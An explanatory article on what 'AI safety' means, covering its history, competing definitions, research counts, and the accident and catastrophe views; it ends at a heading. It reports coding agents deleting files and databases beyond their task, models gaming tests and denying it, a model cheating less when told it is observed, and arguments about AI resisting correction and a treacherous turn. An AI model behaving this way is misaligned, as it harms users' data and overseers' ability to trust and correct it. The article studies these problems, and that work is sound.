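# AI safety: what the term covers and why it is in the news

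## Where the term came from and what the field works on

AI safety is the field that aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave as intended and to prevent harm from them. These aims usually go together, but a system can behave as intended and still cause harm. A driverless car that fails to recognise a pedestrian is not doing what its makers intended. A chatbot that writes a persuasive email for a fraudster trying to steal passwords may be doing what its makers built it to do, which is to write what people ask for, even though someone loses money as a result. Almost any definition of AI safety covers the car's failure, but people disagree about whether the term covers the email, and they disagree more sharply about biased hiring software, lost jobs and human extinction.

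### Accidents, misuse and the main lines of research

The car's failure is an accident, meaning that nobody intended the harm and the system malfunctioned or met a situation its makers had not foreseen. The fraudster's email is misuse, meaning that a person deliberately does harm with a system that works as designed. The two can overlap. Companies that sell chatbots now generally train them to refuse requests like the fraudster's, so a chatbot that writes the email anyway has also malfunctioned.

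Much of the technical work starts from the fact that machine learning systems come without a guarantee of reliability. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which computers pick up patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and both the car and the chatbot use it. Engineers can validate an aircraft and show that its chance of failure is extremely low, but Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out that nobody can yet do the same for a machine learning system, which may fail the first time it meets an unfamiliar situation.

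Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when conditions turn unfamiliar or hostile. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) describes the classic demonstrations. Researchers altered photographs by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier confidently labelled a school bus and a dog as ostriches. Small stickers on a stop sign can make a machine-learning system read it as a speed-limit sign. Researchers call such inputs, built to make a system fail, adversarial examples. Systems can also fail without an attacker, for instance when a hospital runs a model on patients unlike those in its training data.

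Interpretability is the attempt to understand what goes on inside a model. Toner and Acharya think "black box", as these models are often called, is slightly misleading, because it is easy to look inside one but the contents are millions or billions of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. Interpretability researchers build tools to turn those numbers into something a person can follow. Monitoring means watching a running system for signs that it has received an input it cannot handle, that somebody is misusing it, or that its behaviour has changed.

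Alignment is the part of the field that tries to make an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. To train a system, a designer has to turn a goal into something a computer can score, and the system then learns to raise the score. This works well where a good measure exists, such as the percentage of photographs labelled correctly. Helpfulness has no such measure, and a chatbot that learns from users' ratings can learn to flatter them. In one family of methods, called reward learning, the system learns what its objective should be as well as how to meet it.

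An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Some researchers see this risk as the reason to do any of the work above, because a misaligned system much more capable than its overseers might be impossible to correct, whereas a misaligned chatbot is a nuisance. AI ethics is a different research community that studies fairness, accountability, transparency and the social harms AI systems already cause.

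Research on AI safety and research on fairness in AI developed separately. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) traces AI safety to the fear that AI could endanger humanity, and fairness research to the study of bias in data mining. Interest in fairness rose after the news organisation ProPublica reported racial inequalities in the use of machine learning for pretrial detention, and a workshop on the subject grew into an annual conference, FAccT. According to the paper, people in both fields agree that AI systems should be safe and fair, but they differ in the problems they know how to pose. AI safety researchers typically ask whether a machine could learn what people want, while fairness researchers ask how a system distributes its benefits and errors across people and groups.

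### From "friendly AI" to "AI safety"

An early name for the subject was "friendly AI", which came from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky set out the design features that a machine with at least human intelligence would need to be benevolent. An introductory article, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), defines a friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, good for humans and humanity, and gives the machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator* as examples of the opposite.

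People disagreed about what belongs in the field almost from the start. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) already wrote of "safe AI" and objected that the institute had left out politics. Yudkowsky had expected any regulations from Congress to be "completely unworkable" and had thought them unnecessary anyway. Hibbard called this a fundamental error, arguing that the political process was important to making AI safe. Today's definitions still differ on whether AI safety is a branch of engineering or also a matter of law and government.

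Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, then introduced the phrase "AI safety engineering" at a conference in 2011. In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, he called machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that make their own ethical decisions, misguided and proposed a new science of safety engineering instead. He challenged researchers to build systems that can prove they are safe, even while rewriting themselves to become more capable. The new term also changed the task from giving machines a benevolent character to making them safe, which an engineer can hope to test. When MIRI interviewed Yampolskiy about a 2013 version of the argument, the interviewer already used "AI safety" as the name of the goal.

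Before the term "AI safety" spread around 2015, it was used by a small circle concerned with superhuman machines. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher and a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, describes its adoption as an effort to make concern about extinction respectable by broadening it. A term that also covered preventing self-driving car crashes was easier to defend in a university department than one that covered only extinction. Krueger's example is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 research agenda that dealt largely with everyday engineering failures.

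Krueger has long belonged to the community in question and shares its worry, so the account is well informed, but it is one person's reading of many people's motives. The word also came into use in other ways. Yampolskiy had picked it years earlier for a different reason, and machine learning was starting to produce ordinary failures worth studying. The robustness papers in the groups that Toner and Acharya examined were almost nonexistent before 2014, grew slowly in number from about 2015 and surged from about 2017. Robustness researchers were studying failures involving school buses and stop signs, and would have done so whether or not anyone wanted a respectable name for extinction risk. Probably some people broadened the term on purpose, and it also came to cover a growing body of practical work.

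The broader meaning soon caused problems for the people who had wanted it. Some of them promoted a longer term, "AI existential safety", to restore the narrower meaning. Krueger recalls that Yarin Gal, the other research director at the UK institute, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an AI existential safety researcher. Others spoke of "short-term" and "long-term" safety, but Krueger disliked these labels because they assumed that extinction was a distant prospect. Still others switched to "alignment", which Krueger's 2021 doctoral thesis said had become the more popular name for technical work against existential risk. A researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

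The term's meaning has kept changing since. In 2022 Toner and Acharya thought that "AI safety" had come to mean mainly technical research, though they also called it a "fuzzy catch-all". In April 2024 the news site Semafor reported that the definition had recently widened beyond existential risk to include subjects such as bias, which pleased some people in the field and annoyed others. Krueger now finds that people are again using the term as shorthand for preventing extinction, while it also covers a larger set of concerns.

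### Three definitions side by side

Definitions written for outsiders show the differences most clearly. CSET's introductory series defines AI safety as a kind of machine-learning research. The original US AI Safety Institute, set up inside the government's standards agency under President Biden, published a strategy in May 2024. ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) summarises the institute's work as covering a whole spectrum of risks. That is more a mission statement than a definition, but it shows what the US government then took the term to cover. Wikipedia's article, as of late 2026, has the broadest wording.

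| Who defines it | What AI safety addresses | Harms named | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | "Unintended behavior" in machine-learning systems | None in particular | Technical research |
| US AI Safety Institute, 2024 | A "spectrum of risks" | Harm to national security, public safety and individual rights | Science, practice and adoption |
| Wikipedia, 2026 | "Accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences" | Existential risks in particular | Technical research, norms and policy |

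CSET's definition covers only unintended behaviour, so the fraudster's email counts only if the chatbot's makers meant it to refuse, and a surveillance system that works as intended falls outside the field. The institute's definition refers to "risks", which can come from a system that does exactly what its owner wants. It also mentions individual rights, so it includes questions of discrimination and privacy that AI ethics researchers regard as theirs. Of the three definitions, only Wikipedia's mentions misuse or singles out existential risk.

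They also differ about who does the work. CSET limits the term to technical solutions and excludes matters such as how to train the people who operate a system, though it grants that these deserve attention. The U.S. Commerce Department also emphasized research, and one of the institute's two founding principles was that AI safety depends on science, but the institute's remit also included getting safe practices adopted. In the same year, several speakers made a broader case to a federal advisory committee, describing AI as a "sociotechnical system", meaning that its effects depend on the people and institutions around it as well as on the software (NAIAC, 2024). If that description is right, a purely technical definition is too narrow, because badly trained staff can still do damage with a sound model.

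### Why the field is hard to count

AI safety research is hard to measure because people disagree about what counts. The field has no authoritative journal, and the leading research repositories have no single category for it. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project that tracks scientific publishing, therefore had to write its own definition. It counts research that focuses on ensuring that AI systems do their intended job, in real-world conditions, with as few harmful side effects as possible.

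Developers seldom spell out their intentions, so ETO assumes that they do not intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. Research on how to stop driverless cars from killing people, or credit-scoring programs from discriminating illegally by race, therefore counts as AI safety. This assumption brings in a good part of AI ethics, but ETO still excludes philosophical argument about what fairness is, most work on privacy, and anything on indirect effects, such as how widespread AI might destabilise some kinds of government. It ordinarily leaves out research agendas as well, which would seem to exclude "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

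To apply the definition at scale, CSET staff first labelled articles by hand, refining the wording as they worked. ETO then wrote simple automatic rules, many based on keywords, and kept a rule only if at least 74% of the articles it picked out were the right kind. ETO used these rules to roughly label a larger set of articles, trained a classifier on that set, and ran it on every English-language AI article in its database. ETO asks readers to treat the output as estimates.

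ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* put the number of AI safety articles at about 30,000 for 2017 to 2022. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put it at about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, with annual output growing 312% over that period. Safety's share of all AI research was about 2% in both releases because AI research overall was also growing.

ETO published the newest figures, which cover 2019 to 2024, with *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. It lists safety articles by country without a world total, but the 11,829 articles with American authors make up 21%, which implies roughly 56,000 worldwide. The same calculation from ETO's figures for all AI research gives about 1.85 million articles, which would put safety at about 3%. The last column below is also calculated from ETO's counts.

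| Country | AI safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth | Share of world AI safety articles | Share of world AI articles | Safety as a share of the country's AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% | 14% | 4.5% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% | 25% | 1.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% | 4% | 3.9% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% | 4% | 3.2% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% | 10% | 1.2% |

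China publishes far more on AI than the United States and much less on AI safety, though its safety output is growing several times as fast. The Chinese figures need care because, as ETO's *Documentation* explains, the database covers only articles with an English title or abstract, and Chinese-language publication data have become hard to get. Comparing China's share of AI articles with its share of AI safety articles is more reliable than using its raw count, since both shares carry the same restriction, but the comparison would still mislead if Chinese researchers published their safety work disproportionately in Chinese. The American share was 30% in the previous release and is 21% now, but this doesn't show a decline, because ETO revised its data on authors' affiliations in between and the two numbers are not comparable.

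Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. That is about 12%, several times ETO's share. But they compared only five leading AI companies and six American universities, and only on generative AI, while ETO's classifier covered the whole of AI. Neither percentage is the true size of AI safety research, because each depends on what the researchers chose to include.

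There are four main views of what AI safety covers, and many people hold parts of more than one. On the behaves-as-intended view, it is the engineering task of preventing accidents and unintended behaviour. On the catastrophe view, it is mainly about preventing the largest disasters, up to and including human extinction. The all-harms view includes any work aimed at reducing harm from AI, from biased loan decisions to pandemics. On the security view, which several governments now hold, the task is to protect the nation from serious threats such as AI-aided cyberattacks and weapons.

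## Safety as making systems behave as intended

People can define safety as making systems behave as intended without agreeing about where AI is heading. A program that deletes files its user wanted to keep is faulty, whether or not machines ever become smarter than people. An engineer can write down what the program should do, run it a few thousand times, count the failures, change something and count again.

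In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues made this case to other machine-learning researchers. They focused on accidents caused by poor design. Public discussion at the time dwelt on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, but they thought such scenarios were unnecessary and invited imprecise speculation. They wanted problems that researchers could start experimenting on immediately. They also expected these problems to matter more as AI systems took on more important jobs, so someone who worries about superintelligence also has a reason to work on them.

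### Five problems and a cleaning robot

The paper describes five problems and illustrates each with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Ten years later, the best examples come from AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to run commands, edit files and operate a computer for their user.

Negative side effects arise when the designer's goal leaves something out. The robot's designer rewarded it for cleaning without mentioning vases, so it knocks over a vase that stands on the quickest route to the mess. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could also damage walls, sockets and much else. A more general remedy is to penalise the robot according to how much the office differs from its starting state. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot penalised this way would also try to stop everybody else from changing anything. Comparing the office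 with how it would look if the robot had done nothing avoids that problem, but doing nothing can be dangerous, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave four coding agents a folder of five files to tidy. Two files were junk, two belonged to the project, and the fifth looked old but held the only copy of the login details for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted the fifth file. Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, agents overstepped in 0.2% to 27.7% of cases, depending on the product and the model inside it. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports comparable figures from different tests, with agents changing unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks. Qu and colleagues also found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, overstepped in 17.1% of scenarios when the request didn't spell out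 what it could touch and in none of the same scenarios when it did, so explicit limits work if the user thinks of everything that needs protecting.

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the job. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess, for example, can switch off its camera. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation group METR described real cases of models exploiting bugs in scoring code. The same models disavowed cheating when asked, so they had not simply misunderstood what users wanted.

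*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking by setting agents 30 programming tasks, each with visible tests of single features and hidden tests that combine those features. For example, a database that can join tables and group results should be able to do both in one query. A correct program passes both sets of tests, so the paper treats the gap between the two pass rates as reward hacking. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap grew by about 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program. One agent's "compiler", which should have translated programs into machine instructions, was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. Most of the gap need not be cheating of this kind, since an agent can also build each feature honestly but fail to make them work together. Either way, the developer gets a faulty program that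 passes the visible tests.

Some evidence suggests that developers can fix this. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests by the safety firm Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the task in 0.8% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But low scores are becoming harder to trust. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) added one line to a test, telling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that the test measured agents' behaviour. Its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's barely moved. This was a couple of days' work on one test, and peralice calls it tentative. If the result holds up, it is a particular problem for the behaves-as-intended view, which appeals to people largely because the problem it describes can be measured.

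Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when checking all its work takes too much time or effort. A cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but an owner who has to inspect every item saves little work by using it. Software developers now face this problem. Zhao and colleagues observe that coding agents write more code than any developer can review, which leaves automated tests as the only check.

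AI companies have the same difficulty in training, and often use a "reward model", a second model that scores answers in place of a person. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes how a reward model at OpenAI gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them, OpenAI used their answers to train further models, and several ended up bringing up creatures excessively. A less noticeable preference could spread in the same way.

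Safe exploration concerns what a system tries while it is learning. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should never put a wet mop in a socket. Today's agents do most of their learning before anyone uses them, so the 2016 problem describes them only loosely, but they still try things on real machines to see what works. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files. Of these, 39% are deletions, some of them of whole drives, and 42% involve harm outside the project the agent was working on. Some of the damage, such as the leak of a password, can't be undone. Qu and colleagues cite two cases from businesses. In 2025 an agent from the software company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records, and in 2026 an agent running in the code editor Cursor erased the live database of a company called PocketOS, along with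 its backup. Collections like this show what can go wrong but not how often, because nobody reports the times when nothing goes wrong.

Distributional shift means that a system faces conditions that differ from those it trained on, as when the office robot is put to work on a factory floor. In XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 20.6% of a new set of realistic computer tasks, though it had scored 83.5% on the older test. Much of the drop is due to difficulty, since the new tasks take a skilled person about 1.6 hours and the older ones took two minutes. But some of it looks like shift, because agents used to computers that don't change on their own kept following their plan after a new message had changed the task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a clearer case, in which models that had been told they were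 in a simulation broke into real companies' systems because a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

### Safety as acceptable risk

Engineers were studying accidents decades before AI safety research began. Safety science, the discipline that manages the risk of harm from aircraft, power plants and medical devices, recognises that almost nothing is free of risk. According to *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025), its dominant definition of safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and harm means injury or damage to human health, property or the environment. The paper uses this definition as a baseline for arguing that the meaning of "safety" has since expanded to cover other things.

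International standards apply the definition. IEC 61508 covers safety-related electrical, electronic and programmable systems in general, and ISO 26262 adapts it to cars. Under ISO 26262, a carmaker grades each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the driving situation arises and whether the driver could avert the harm. A worse grade brings stricter requirements. Compliance often serves as evidence that a company has met its legal duties.

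Qu and colleagues measured how often one Anthropic model, Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in several products. It did so in 27.7% of runs in the worst product and in 1.1% in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. Suppose a company uses the worst product for 1,000 tidying jobs a year, one overstep in a hundred destroys something important, and each such loss costs $20,000. The expected yearly cost is then 1,000 × 0.277 × 0.01 × $20,000 = $55,400. If good backups cut the cost of each loss to $500, the expected yearly cost would fall to $1,385.

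| Arrangement | Oversteps a year | Serious losses a year | Cost of each | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes ahead, no backups | 277 | 2.77 | $20,000 | $55,400 |
| Agent stops to ask, no backups | 11 | 0.11 | $20,000 | $2,200 |
| Agent goes ahead, backups | 277 | 2.77 | $500 | $1,385 |
| Agent stops to ask, backups | 11 | 0.11 | $500 | $55 |

If the company accepts losses of up to $5,000 a year, only the top row is unsafe. Asking lowers the likelihood of harm, and backups lower its severity. The dollar figures are invented, and the measured rates are probably too high for ordinary chores, because Qu and colleagues chose scenarios that tempt an agent to overstep. The products also differ in ways other than whether they ask.

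Someone has to choose the $5,000, because the arithmetic doesn't produce it. Fearnley and Habli stress that what counts as acceptable is a value judgement, which varies by industry and use. That judgement is harder to make for AI than for aircraft, according to *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond that grew out of a workshop at Northwestern University. A safe aircraft arrives with its passengers unhurt. A safe AI system might be one that harms nobody, does more good than harm, or does less harm than whatever it replaced. Workshop participants also thought that scale mattered as much as the harm to each person. If the company in the example used the same agent for 100,000 jobs a year instead of 1,000, every cost in the last column would be a hundred times higher.

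### The system around the model

Every improvement in that table leaves the model unchanged. Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, thinks AI safety has largely missed the possibility of making systems safer this way. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) criticises the approach of "Concrete Problems" for concentrating on the objective, the data and the model while neglecting how people use the system. It draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, who holds that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. For example, flying is safe even though weather forecasts are often wrong, because pilots get fresh measurements and know how to react. A face-recognition system that is always right can still do great harm if someone uses it to persecute a minority.

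Dobbe's main example is a crash in Florida in May 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a lorry crossing the road and the driver died. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the lorry's white side against a bright sky, and stressed that drivers must stay attentive. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods, and that the system could not have identified a crossing lorry. Better vision would be one remedy. Dobbe also suggests restricting the system to situations in which its mistakes can't lead to a crash, which engineers would not think of if they studied only the vision software.

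A component can also work well in one setting and be deadly in another. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recall in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing defended a new subsystem in its 737 MAX 8 by pointing to its success in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. Kroll and colleagues likewise consider good alignment or robustness scores necessary for a model, but not enough to establish that a hospital or police force using it is safe.

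Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, turned this idea into a plan for testing. They worked at Google DeepMind, so the system-safety argument has support inside the industry as well as among its critics. They proposed evaluating a system in three layers, while most safety testing at the time covered only the first, capability. For misinformation, a capability test measures how often the model gets facts wrong. A study of human interaction measures whether people believe the errors, which may depend on how clearly the product labels its output. The third layer covers society as a whole, including whether people have trustworthy sources to check against.

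The case for system safety is strong where engineers can map the setting, as with a car or an aircraft. System safety is much harder to apply to a chatbot that people use for homework, medical questions and contracts. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron and recommends simpler, purpose-built systems for many safety-critical jobs. That may be good advice for a hospital, but it offers little help with the general-purpose systems people already use.

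System safety also complicates the phrase "as intended". Kroll and colleagues note that accidents can happen even when every part does what its designers meant it to do. Someone who holds the behaves-as-intended view can answer that the intention for the whole arrangement is what matters, and nobody intended the Tesla, its driver and the road to produce a death. This seems a fair answer, but it leaves open whose intentions for the whole arrangement count.

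### Intended by whom?

Dobbe wrote the 2025 paper in reply to the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts. Dobbe complained that the survey warned of "unintended harm" without making clear whose intentions counted. Dobbe argues that developers are responsible for preventing a malfunction once they can foresee it, and that describing the harm in terms of what users intended shifts the blame to people who could not have spotted the fault.

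The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Dobbe discusses in the 2022 paper, is a hard case for the view. Officials used a risk-scoring system to look for fraud and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families. Many fell into debt and had to sell their homes. Dobbe says the algorithms discriminated by ethnicity and income. One could call the result an accident, because the officials wanted to find fraud and presumably did not want to ruin innocent people. But the system flagged families for investigation, as its owners wished, and the families had no say in its purpose. ETO's assumption about what developers intend avoids this difficulty only by replacing the developer's intentions with a reasonable outsider's values.

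Most cases are much easier to judge than this one. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) lists unintended behaviours as concrete changes to a computer, such as deleting a file, stopping a program or sending a message without permission. When Qu and colleagues relabelled 50 of their runs as a check, agreement was 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some cases are therefore borderline, but many are clear without a theory of human values. For example, a person who asks for a tidy folder does not want the only copy of their login details destroyed.

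This reply fails when the owner's intention is itself the problem, as with face recognition built for persecution. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harm and AI security as resisting deliberate attacks on an AI system. A government that uses its own system as designed falls outside both definitions, since the harm is intended and nobody has attacked the system. One can consistently say that this is a matter for law and politics, in which engineers have no special competence, but "AI safety" defined this way leaves out some of the worst things people could do with AI.

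### The model and its setting

Misuse poses a different difficulty, even for those who want AI safety to cover it, because a model may not have the information needed to recognise it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A fraudster's email may say only that a deadline is near and that the reader should open the attachment, as thousands of honest emails do. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the model isn't given, so a model that reliably refused to write such emails would have to refuse to write the honest ones too. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They still think that training models to refuse has some use. Sexual images of children, for example, are harmful whatever anyone does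 with them, and a model should never produce them.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that blanket statements don't help anyone choose. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse and say that it applies less strongly to accidents. Qu and colleagues measured one kind of accident, in which a system oversteps. Moving Sonnet 4.6 from one product to another changed its rate of overstepping by as much as 26.6 percentage points, while changing the model inside a single product changed the rate by at most 15.9. The product had the larger effect, but a difference of 15.9 points is large enough that the model matters too.

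The argument also depends on how little context a model has, and agents have far more than the chatbots of 2024 did. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, an agent found that the computer had about 398 megabytes of disk space left, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway and filled the disk. It had the information it needed but did not act on it, a fault that better training could correct. Agents also have enough context to refuse some misuse. If a fraudster asks one agent to write the email and build the fake login page, the agent has both parts of the crime in its context and can refuse. A more careful fraudster will split the work between two accounts, and then the email scanner is again the better defence.

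## Safety as preventing catastrophe

When an AI agent wipes a company's database, the company can restore a backup, compensate its customers and find out what went wrong. People who hold the catastrophe view worry most about failures that nobody could repair, compensate for or investigate afterwards. They may still think ordinary accidents matter, but they see losing control of systems more capable than people as a different problem, and as the main reason to have a field called AI safety.

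### The argument in its holders' terms

The argument predates the field. El Louadi (2025), in the critical study *Humanity in the Age of AI*, traces it from the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The AI researcher Richard Ngo summarized the argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches or exceeds human reasoning in most areas. In Ngo's version, people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, these AIs will pursue large-scale goals on their own, those goals will conflict with ours, and the AIs would therefore end up in control of humanity's future.

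Nothing suggests that human ability is an upper limit. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that did it better than people could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Slower progress could also take AI past human ability, so the argument doesn't depend on an explosion. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. In September 2026, he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

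A more capable system does not necessarily have better goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. His well-known hypothetical example is a superintelligent machine that wants only to make paperclips and has no reason to stop when it runs out of materials people can spare. The present-day worry is about training, and *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes two ways it can go wrong. Designers can reward the wrong thing, which is how reward hacking starts, or they can reward the right thing and the system can still learn a different goal that happened to earn the same reward. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, so they could not tell from its training scores whether it had learned to get the coin or to reach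 the end. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end.

Many different goals give a system the same reasons to acquire resources and avoid correction, a pattern called instrumental convergence. Money and computing power help with almost any project, and a system that is switched off or given a new goal will not achieve its old one. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI* warns that a superintelligence would seek resources and remove obstacles, and that humans could be both. It would not have to hate anyone to do this, but it would need some degree of agency, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe as the ability to take a series of actions towards a distant goal without supervision. A program that answers one question and stops has little reason to acquire more computing power.

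The last step is that people might get no second attempt. Aircraft became safe largely because engineers studied crashes and changed the next design. Yudkowsky has long argued that people might not recover from the first serious failure of a superhuman AI, so the method has to work the first time. Testing might not help much, because of what Bostrom called a "treacherous turn", in which a system that understands its position behaves well while people can still correct it and stops once they can't. In a small experiment by peralice, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less once it knew that the test measured its behaviour, which is a milder, related behaviour if the result holds up.

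Some people who hold this view expect humans to lose influence slowly. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), a contributor describes both a sudden "rogue AI" event and a "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose their influence bit by bit, with no single moment of takeover. The contributor thinks complete disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not.

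Each step is uncertain, and small disagreements about the steps compound. Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, can multiply those chances to get an overall probability of about 41%. Someone who gives each step 50% gets about 6%. The physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) warns in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that the uncertainties may be linked, so multiplying separate guesses can mislead. For instance, evidence that a system had concealed its goals should raise one's estimate both that the goals differ from ours and that the system would resist correction.

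The argument is about future systems. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

### Why holders want a field of their own

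One reason to focus AI safety on preventing catastrophe is the number of lives at stake. About 8 billion people are alive, so lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation. Many people who hold this view also count future generations. Longtermism is the view that people who may live in the distant future matter a great deal to what we should do now, and anyone who accepts it will think extinction is far worse still. The contributor to the Imagining the Digital Future Center writes that all other efforts at resilience "are meaningless if humanity goes extinct", a conclusion about priorities that doesn't depend on longtermism.

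For a long time very few people worked on the problem. Most academics dismissed it as "very fringe", Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. The neglect was a reason to join, because an extra researcher can make more difference in a small field than in a crowded one. That reason has weakened, as applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers, have risen roughly twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

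People who hold this view also think the technical problem differs from ordinary reliability, because a capable AI system, unlike a faulty brake, might notice that it is being inspected and look for ways around its makers' controls. Computer-security specialists already plan for intelligent opponents, but unlike AI developers, they don't usually have to build those opponents and get useful work out of them.

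One response is to rely less on tests and more on proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposed combining a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of what the AI must never cause, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's actions stay within those limits. If an AI ran a power grid, the model would predict how the grid responds to each command, the statement would set limits on voltage, and the verifier would reject any controller without a proof that the voltage stays within them. Such a proof would hold even if the controller was trying to deceive its makers, as long as the model of the grid was accurate. This seems achievable for a power grid. It is much harder to see how anyone could model human society accurately enough to rule out manipulation, and a superintelligence might do a lot of damage by talking to people.

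For these reasons, the broad meaning of "AI safety" came to bother some of the people who had promoted it. If the term covers pedestrian detection and biased lending, a university can hire an "AI safety" professor, or a foundation can spend its whole "AI safety" budget, without anyone working on loss of control. The tens of thousands of articles that ETO counts cover far more than loss of control, so they do not show that this problem is well studied. The name "AI existential safety" let people say which part they meant. Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour a broad definition, but they agree that the choice of definition influences who collaborates, what research people take seriously and which experts politicians consult.

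The complaint about dilution seems justified about budgets, but it is weaker as a description of the research, because much of the work serves both purposes. A reliable way to tell when a coding agent is gaming its tests would help the agent's customers, and probably also anyone who fears a treacherous turn. Separation also has drawbacks. Transformer reports that established language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability "reinvent" existing methods because they don't engage with the mainstream conferences.

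### The community behind the view

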